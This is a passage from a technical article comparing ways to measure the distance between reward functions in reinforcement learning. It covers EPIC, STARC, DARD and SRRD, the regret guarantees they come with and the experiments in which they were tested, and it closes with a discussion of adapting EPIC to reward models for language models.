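Averaged over the coin toss, R₁ gives 0.01 for a and −0.01 for b, while R₂ gives −0.01 for a and 0.01 for b, so the best policy under R₁ is the worst under R₂. Canonical shaping leaves these values unchanged because the average reward for leaving either state is zero. With uniform coverage, the correlation is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is 0.01. Replacing 0.01 in the construction with a smaller number can bring the distance as close to zero as we like, and the best policy under R₁ will still be the worst under R₂.

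The theorem still holds here. With γ = 0.9 and a random starting state, the agent that optimises R₂ has a regret of 0.2 under R₁, which is the most any policy could lose. K is 2 and the size of R₁ is about 1, so the theorem allows a regret of up to 3.2.

Skalse and colleagues call a pseudometric d sound if, in a given environment, there is a constant U such that

regret ≤ U × attainable range × d(R₁, R₂)

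for all reward functions and all pairs of policies that R₂ ranks in the order above. The example shows that EPIC is not sound, because no U works for every choice of reward functions. For one fixed R₁ with a positive attainable range, the ratio of its size to that range is also fixed, so relative regret does still go to zero with the EPIC distance. A benchmark designer who knows the true reward and the dynamics could calculate this ratio and check whether it is dangerously high.

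### A large distance between harmless differences

EPIC can also give a large distance when there is no regret. In another example from Skalse and colleagues, R₁ gives 1 for taking action a in state x and staying there, a small positive reward (here 0.1) for taking a in x and landing in y, and 0 for every other transition. R₂ is the same with the two positive rewards swapped.

If action a keeps the agent in x with probability 0.8, its expected reward there is 0.82 under R₁ and 0.28 under R₂. Every other state-action pair has an expected reward of zero under both. Each policy's return under R₂ is therefore 0.28/0.82 times its return under R₁, so the two functions rank all policies identically. Other dynamics give a different ratio, but it is always positive, so the rankings agree in every environment.

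With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions, the canonical versions of R₁ and R₂ have a correlation of 0.025, so their EPIC distance is about 0.70, nearly the same as for unrelated rewards.

This is compatible with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, which is about changes that preserve the optimal policies of every reward function. Turning R₁ into R₂ preserves R₁'s optimal policies, but adding the same change to another reward function could alter its optimal policies.

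### STARC metrics

Skalse and colleagues propose a family of pseudometrics called STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, that avoids both problems. A STARC metric takes three steps:

1. Convert each reward function into a canonical version with a linear function c. Two reward functions must get the same canonical version exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution.
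2. Divide each canonical version by its size, according to some norm. If it is zero everywhere, leave it at zero.
3. Measure the distance between the results with a norm, or with a metric that stays within constant factors of one.

EPIC has the same structure, but its first step removes only potential shaping. One way to remove both is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), which uses a fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. Then

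c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where S' follows the real transition dynamics for s and a. Averaging over S' removes S'-redistribution. Shaping by Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the two V terms cancel the shaping, much as the average rewards do in EPIC.

In the coin-toss example, V is zero in both states under the random policy. VAL gives 0.01 for a and −0.01 for b under R₁, and the opposite under R₂. Dividing each result by its size leaves the two as far apart as possible. In the swapped-rewards example, one canonical version is a positive multiple of the other, so the distance is zero.

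Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound. They also prove that every STARC metric is complete, which means that there is a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, some pair of policies ranked in this way by R₂ has

regret ≥ L × attainable range × d(R₁, R₂).

A small distance is sufficient for low worst-case regret if the pseudometric is sound, and necessary if it is complete. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a sound and complete pseudometric must give two reward functions a distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. Any two such pseudometrics are also within constant factors of each other. For these reasons, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) calls a STARC metric the "right" way to measure the difference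 between reward functions.

These results have a geometric explanation. Each policy can be described by a list of how often it makes each transition, with later visits discounted. Its expected return is the sum of each frequency times that transition's reward, so a reward function is a direction in the space of these lists, and the best policy is the one furthest along it. Worst-case regret depends on the angle between two reward functions, counting only directions in which policies can differ. STARC metrics follow this angle up to constant factors. EPIC also counts the directions that correspond to S'-redistribution, in which policies cannot differ. Under EPIC, opposite rewards therefore look similar when they share a large component in such a direction, and equivalent rewards look unrelated when they differ there.

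The proofs of these guarantees assume finitely many states and actions. They show that U and L exist in each environment but don't give general values for them, so two STARC metrics can differ considerably in practice. Worst-case regret also covers all pairs of policies, not just optimal ones. In the earlier example with states A, B and C, an optimal agent goes to A under both reward functions, but moving from B to C is an improvement under only one of them, so their STARC distance is positive. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is a fairly strong definition of regret and that a weaker one might allow more permissive metrics.

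### The dispute over transition dynamics

STARC metrics depend on the transition dynamics, because the dynamics determine which changes in reward count as S'-redistribution. Any change to the reward for an impossible transition counts, as Skalse and colleagues noted in their 2022 paper on invariance. A STARC metric is therefore unaffected by the reward a learned function gives to an impossible transition, such as a robot teleporting. It is also unaffected by mistakes about transitions that are impossible now but may become possible later.

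In the A, B, C example, suppose C is unreachable in training. Both reward functions prefer A to B, so their STARC distance in the training environment is zero, and their disagreement about C appears only if C becomes reachable in deployment. EPIC can detect the disagreement in advance if its coverage distribution includes transitions to C.

Gleave and colleagues had already argued that no distance between reward functions can set a lower limit on regret in arbitrary environments. They imagine an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does, so all policies earn the same and regret is always zero. This holds for rewards that depend only on states, but it can fail when rewards depend on the action, as in the coin-toss example, where the agent can still earn more by choosing a. The argument doesn't apply to STARC metrics, because they change with the environment, and in this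 one they give a distance of zero between any two state-only rewards. It also doesn't explain EPIC's result on the swapped rewards, because those agree in every environment.

Skalse and colleagues do not consider the dependence on dynamics a meaningful limitation, because VAL needs only samples of what happens after each action, and these are always available in reinforcement learning. They suggest judging a reward function for a different environment using that environment's dynamics. This works when the user has a simulator of the new environment or can collect data in it, but not when it is unknown in advance how the dynamics will change.

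Nyanhongo and colleagues object to the computation VAL requires. It needs the values V(s), and estimating them in large environments means training a neural network. They find this somewhat contradictory for a method meant to avoid policy learning, since evaluating a policy can take about as much computation as learning one. VAL keeps its policy fixed, so it avoids having to search for a good policy and the risk of failing to find one. But its values depend on the reward function, so each new reward function needs its own estimate, whereas EPIC only has to query the reward function on a batch of transitions.

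## How well does EPIC judge learned reward functions in practice?

The regret bound is too loose to be much help in interpreting an EPIC distance, so users have to rely on experiments. Gleave and colleagues ran the first ones in simulated control tasks. They had no established method to compare EPIC with, so they devised two baselines.

Episode Return Correlation (ERC) calculates the return of each recorded episode under both reward functions and converts the correlation between the returns into a Pearson distance. It is easy to implement, but shaping can distort it. Over a long episode, shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return, which doesn't affect the correlation if every episode starts in the same state. If episodes start in states with very different potentials, the return depends mostly on the starting state. Shaping two unrelated reward functions with the same large potential then brings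 their ERC distance close to 0, and shaping them with opposite potentials brings it close to 1.

Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches all the reward functions equivalent to R_A for the one closest to R_B. It then divides the remaining gap by the gap that a reward of zero would leave, which should give a number between 0 and 1. In large environments, the search trains a neural network to represent the potential and may not find the best one. If it doesn't, both gaps are too large, so their ratio can be wrong in either direction.

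### Hand-written rewards and running times

In the PointMass task, an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the origin. A sparse reward gives 1 within 0.05 of the origin, and a dense reward adds shaping based on the distance to it. Gleave and colleagues wrote each reward with and without a penalty for strong acceleration. The sparse and dense rewards with the penalty are equivalent, as are the two without it. EPIC gave both pairs a distance below 0.001. For one of the pairs, NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC gave 0.56.

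ERC did better in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where some rewards were for running and others for backflips. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between every running reward and every backflip reward, as if they were unrelated. ERC gave a smaller distance when both rewards favoured the same direction of travel. EPIC compares single transitions, which may be why it did not detect a similarity that builds up over an episode.

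Gleave and colleagues also timed 25 comparisons among five PointMass rewards:

| Method | Time in seconds | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, small samples | 17 | 0.023 |
| EPIC, full samples | 6,738 | 0.006 |
| ERC | 1,376 | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 29,769 | 0.316 |
| Policy training | 14,745 | – |

The 17-second version of EPIC used batches of 4,096 samples instead of 32,768, and three random seeds instead of 30. The full version took almost two hours, a little under half the estimated time for policy training. That estimate assumes training three policies for each of the five rewards, at 16 minutes and 23 seconds per policy. The large saving therefore comes from accepting a less precise answer, although an interval of 0.023 is narrow enough to separate most of the rewards in the experiments below.

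### Learned rewards in a maze

The main test of learned rewards used PointMaze, in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained four reward functions on data generated from the true reward. They trained one by regression, one by preference comparison, and two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward function together with a policy that imitates demonstrations. One AIRL reward depended only on the state, and the other on the state and action.

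They then trained new policies on each reward function, with nine random seeds, and scored them with the true reward. They did this in the original maze and in a second one with the wall moved, where a policy from the original maze would run straight into the wall. The EPIC distances below use mixed coverage, from runs that switched at random between an expert policy and random actions. The table includes Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues wrote by hand to make the distances misleading.

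| Reward function | EPIC distance from true reward | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00004 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparison | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances separate the rewards that work from those that fail in both the original and altered mazes, although they were computed only from transitions in the original. They are less informative about how badly a reward fails. Mirage's distance is less than half that of the second AIRL reward, but policies trained on the two rewards do equally badly. In the altered maze, policies trained on the preference reward earned higher returns than those trained on the true reward, so the returns partly reflect how easy a reward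 is to optimise.

The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as much as policies trained on the true reward. Judging the AIRL rewards by those policies would have been a serious mistake, which EPIC avoided. Gleave and colleagues also measured distance and regret at intermediate stages of reward learning and found that they followed each other closely.

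### Mirage and the choice of coverage

Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the real goal. An agent acting at random rarely reaches that spot. With coverage from random actions, Mirage's EPIC distance was 0.017, lower than for any learned reward (regression had 0.036). With coverage from the expert alone, it was 0.00005. Only the mixed coverage exposed the problem, because the expert often got the agent around the wall and the random actions then took it off the direct path.

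Gleave and colleagues point out that any method that treats a reward function as a black box, including the rollout method, can judge it only on the transitions the method visits. But the rollout method has an advantage here, because an agent trained on Mirage is rewarded for finding the faulty spot, whereas a fixed coverage distribution includes that spot only by chance or design. Policy training did reveal the failure in this experiment.

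The four learned rewards were less sensitive to coverage. Each one's EPIC distance from the true reward varied by less than a factor of two across random, expert and mixed coverage, and their ranking stayed the same. Under NPEC, the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the reward learned from preferences with random coverage, but only twice as far with expert coverage.

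Deliberately bad coverage could change EPIC's ranking of the rewards. In a test called Jail, random actions took place inside a small square that excluded the goal. The regression reward, the best of the four, then had a distance of 0.705, which was worse than the preference reward's 0.463 and the second AIRL reward's 0.558. Mirage had a distance of 0.00003. Gleave and colleagues report that the ranking changed under only one of their four bad distributions, but their own figures show that the two AIRL rewards also swap places when coverage comes from a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

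All this evidence on learned rewards comes from four reward functions in two versions of one maze, and the labels were artificial. It shows that EPIC can distinguish clear successes from clear failures, but four cases are too few to establish what distance is safe in another task.

### DARD and impossible transitions

Wulfe and colleagues suspected that EPIC would do worse on other tasks, because canonical shaping asks a learned reward function about impossible transitions that it never saw in training. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic transitions. In place of the canonical reward, it uses

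R(s, a, s') − m₁ + γm₂ − γm₃,

where the three corrections are average rewards for a random action A:

- m₁ is the average reward for leaving s, with a next state S' that the model predicts for taking A in s.
- m₂ is the average reward for leaving s', with a next state S'' that the model predicts for taking A in s'.
- m₃ is the average reward for going from S' to S'' by action A.

The second step, the Pearson distance, is the same as in EPIC.

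Shaping still cancels, even if the model is wrong. The last term pairs a neighbour of s with a neighbour of s', although the agent may not be able to move between them in one step. The cancellation requires this pairing because shaping adds γ²E[Φ(S'')] to γm₂, which only a last term with the same distribution of S'' can remove.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, the agent moves to a goal while avoiding other balls, and in Reacher, it controls a robot arm. One of their reward functions was correct on possible transitions and returned random noise on impossible ones. They trained another by regression on real transitions and a third on shuffled data that included impossible transitions. The figures below use coverage from random actions.

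| Task | Reward function | EPIC | DARD | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression, shuffled data | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 |
| Bouncing Balls | Preference comparison | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Noise on impossible transitions | 0.529 | 0.000 | 83.4 |
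| Reacher | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Regression, shuffled data | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Reacher | Preference comparison | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The two regression rewards differ only in their training data, so the data explains the difference in their EPIC distances. In Bouncing Balls, including impossible transitions reduces the distance from 0.690 to 0.014. In Reacher, EPIC puts the preference reward closer to the true reward than the ordinary regression reward, although policies trained on the preference reward earn less than half as much. DARD ranks the two correctly, but its distances, 0.050 and 0.064, are too close to suggest such a large difference in return.

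Wulfe and colleagues designed Bouncing Balls to be a hard test for EPIC. They gave the reward networks features, such as the squared distance between positions before and after a step, that take extreme values on impossible transitions, such as when an agent teleports. PointMaze was easy for EPIC because its true reward doesn't depend on the next state. Networks trained there tend to ignore the next state too, so impossible transitions have little effect on EPIC's results.

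DARD did poorly in Wulfe and colleagues' PointMaze tests. With random coverage, it gave a distance of 0.195 between a reward learned by regression and the true reward, while EPIC gave 0.015. Steps in PointMaze are so short that neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, so when DARD subtracts the neighbours' rewards, mostly the network's errors remain. When Wulfe and colleagues made each step five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. They recommend DARD only where rewards differ noticeably between nearby transitions and the dynamics will stay about the same after training.

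Skalse and colleagues object that DARD's last term depends on s and s' jointly, in a way that potential shaping cannot, so the transformed reward, unlike EPIC's canonical reward, may favour different policies from the original. Wulfe and colleagues also prove no regret bound for DARD, so two rewards might be close under DARD and still lead to a large loss.

Skalse and colleagues add that impossible transitions can still affect DARD. In their example, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, and two rewards differ only on transitions that never happen. The DARD distance is positive even though every policy earns zero under both rewards. The example depends on a coverage distribution that includes impossible transitions, whereas Wulfe and colleagues took their distribution from recorded behaviour. In other environments, though, the last term in DARD's formula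 can bring in impossible transitions even with recorded behaviour.

### A larger test

Skalse and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments of 32 states and four actions. For each pair they calculated the regret between optimal policies, and they checked how well 223 distances correlated with that regret. EPIC's correlation was 0.778 and DARD's was 0.782. A STARC metric that uses Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL) and the same norm as EPIC reached 0.856.

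Based on the squares of these correlations, EPIC accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret and VAL for about 73%. Skalse and colleagues call the improvement noticeable, while Nyanhongo and colleagues call it marginal. It was at least consistent, since VAL beat EPIC's canonical shaping in 40 of 42 combinations of norms and distance measures. The choice of norm could matter more than the choice between EPIC and VAL. Switching EPIC to norms based on the largest single value reduced its correlation from 0.778 to 0.052.

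These conditions suited STARC, because the environments were random enough for S'-redistribution to matter and small enough to calculate every value exactly. The rewards were also random rather than learned, so the test didn't cover networks that give arbitrary outputs on unfamiliar transitions.

VAL was less accurate when Skalse and colleagues estimated it from samples in Reacher. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of itself was 0.90, when the correct answer is 0. A distance of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.6 between two rewards. VAL did rank the four tested rewards correctly, with the negated true reward furthest away at 1.71. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the estimates are good enough for ranking, but a user who wants to know whether one learned reward is acceptable would need more than a ranking.

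Nyanhongo and colleagues designed the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) for datasets in which most transitions are missing. They say DARD improves on EPIC by using more realistic transitions, but find that it is still highly sensitive to missing ones. The extra averages in SRRD's canonical reward make the distance less dependent on any one set of sampled transitions. They tested SRRD in seven domains, including StarCraft II and the medical dataset MIMIC-IV. In one experiment, they learned rewards from the behaviour of different agents, then identified each agent by finding the most similar rewards. SRRD was better than the earlier distances at grouping rewards from the same agent and separating those from different agents.

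### Uses and rivals

Gleave and colleagues recommend reporting the EPIC distance alongside the results of trained policies. Wulfe and colleagues suggest a use that needs no true reward. A company that regularly retrains a reward function on new data could measure how far each version is from the last one that worked well in deployment. If the distance were large, staff would inspect the transitions where the two versions disagree. This could catch unintended changes, but not mistakes that both versions share.

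The need for a true reward is the main objection of Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a reward function with a person's preferences between trajectories, or between mixtures of trajectories. If P is the number of pairs on which the two agree and Q the number on which they disagree, the coefficient is

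(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where X₀ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward function and Y₀ those that tie only for the person. It runs from −1 to 1. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the same formula.

For example, Muslimani and colleagues describe a driving reward function that gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% risk of crashing that is otherwise safe has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Suppose a person would rather stay parked, but their ranking matches the reward function's on the other five of the six pairs these four options form. The coefficient is then (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

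Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, who had to choose between reward functions. Compared with seeing only the reward functions, also seeing the coefficient increased by 41% the rate at which they chose rewards that produced good policies. The study did not compare the coefficient with EPIC. Like ERC, the coefficient uses the returns of whole trajectories, and potential shaping leaves it unchanged only if the trajectories compared have the same distribution of starting states.

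Some researchers now prefer this coefficient even when they know the true reward. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) learned rewards for pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic. They judged each one by how closely its ranking of 500 trajectories matched the true reward's. They rejected the rollout method because training policies in these tasks takes a lot of computation and finding optimal ones is intractable. Gleave and colleagues gave much the same reason for EPIC, which the paper does not cite. The 500 trajectories came from successive stages of training on the true reward, so they include both poor and good behaviour, but the comparison could still miss an error like Mirage's that such training never encounters.

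### What EPIC would need for language models

The experiments above use mazes, robots, games and medical data, but not text. Reward models for language are mostly judged by ranking accuracy, which only weakly predicts the results of training, so a better measure would be useful. To apply EPIC to these models, researchers would first need a way to describe text as states and actions.

The simplest way is to treat the prompt as the state and the complete answer as the action, after which the episode ends. Preference data usually compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a number b(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best answer. In this setup, adding b(x) is a form of potential shaping, with a potential of −b(x) for the prompt and 0 for the end state.

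Ignoring these per-prompt offsets can make reward models with the same preferences look almost opposite. Suppose one model scores two answers to a first prompt 2 and 1, and two answers to a second prompt 12 and 11. Another model gives 12 and 11 for the first prompt, and 2 and 1 for the second. The models agree on which answer to each prompt is better and by how much, but their scores have a correlation of −0.98 and a Pearson distance of 0.995. Subtracting each prompt's average score leaves 0.5 and −0.5 for both prompts under both models, so the distance falls to 0.

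EPIC's canonical shaping would take that average over answers drawn independently of the prompt. The reward model would then have to score mismatched pairs, such as a cake recipe given in answer to a tax question, much as a robot's reward function has to score physically impossible movements. A sensible change, similar to DARD's, would be to sample several answers to each prompt from a language model. The offset would still cancel because it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. With 1,000 prompts and 16 answers to each, the comparison would need 16,000 scores from each reward model and no training.

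Two difficulties would remain. The comparison would need a proxy for the true reward, such as a reward model trained on far more human data. Coverage would also be a problem, because reinforcement learning trains a language model to give high-scoring answers, including odd ones it would rarely have produced before training. If the reward model overrates such answers, a sample taken before training could miss the error, just as random actions missed the mirage in the maze.
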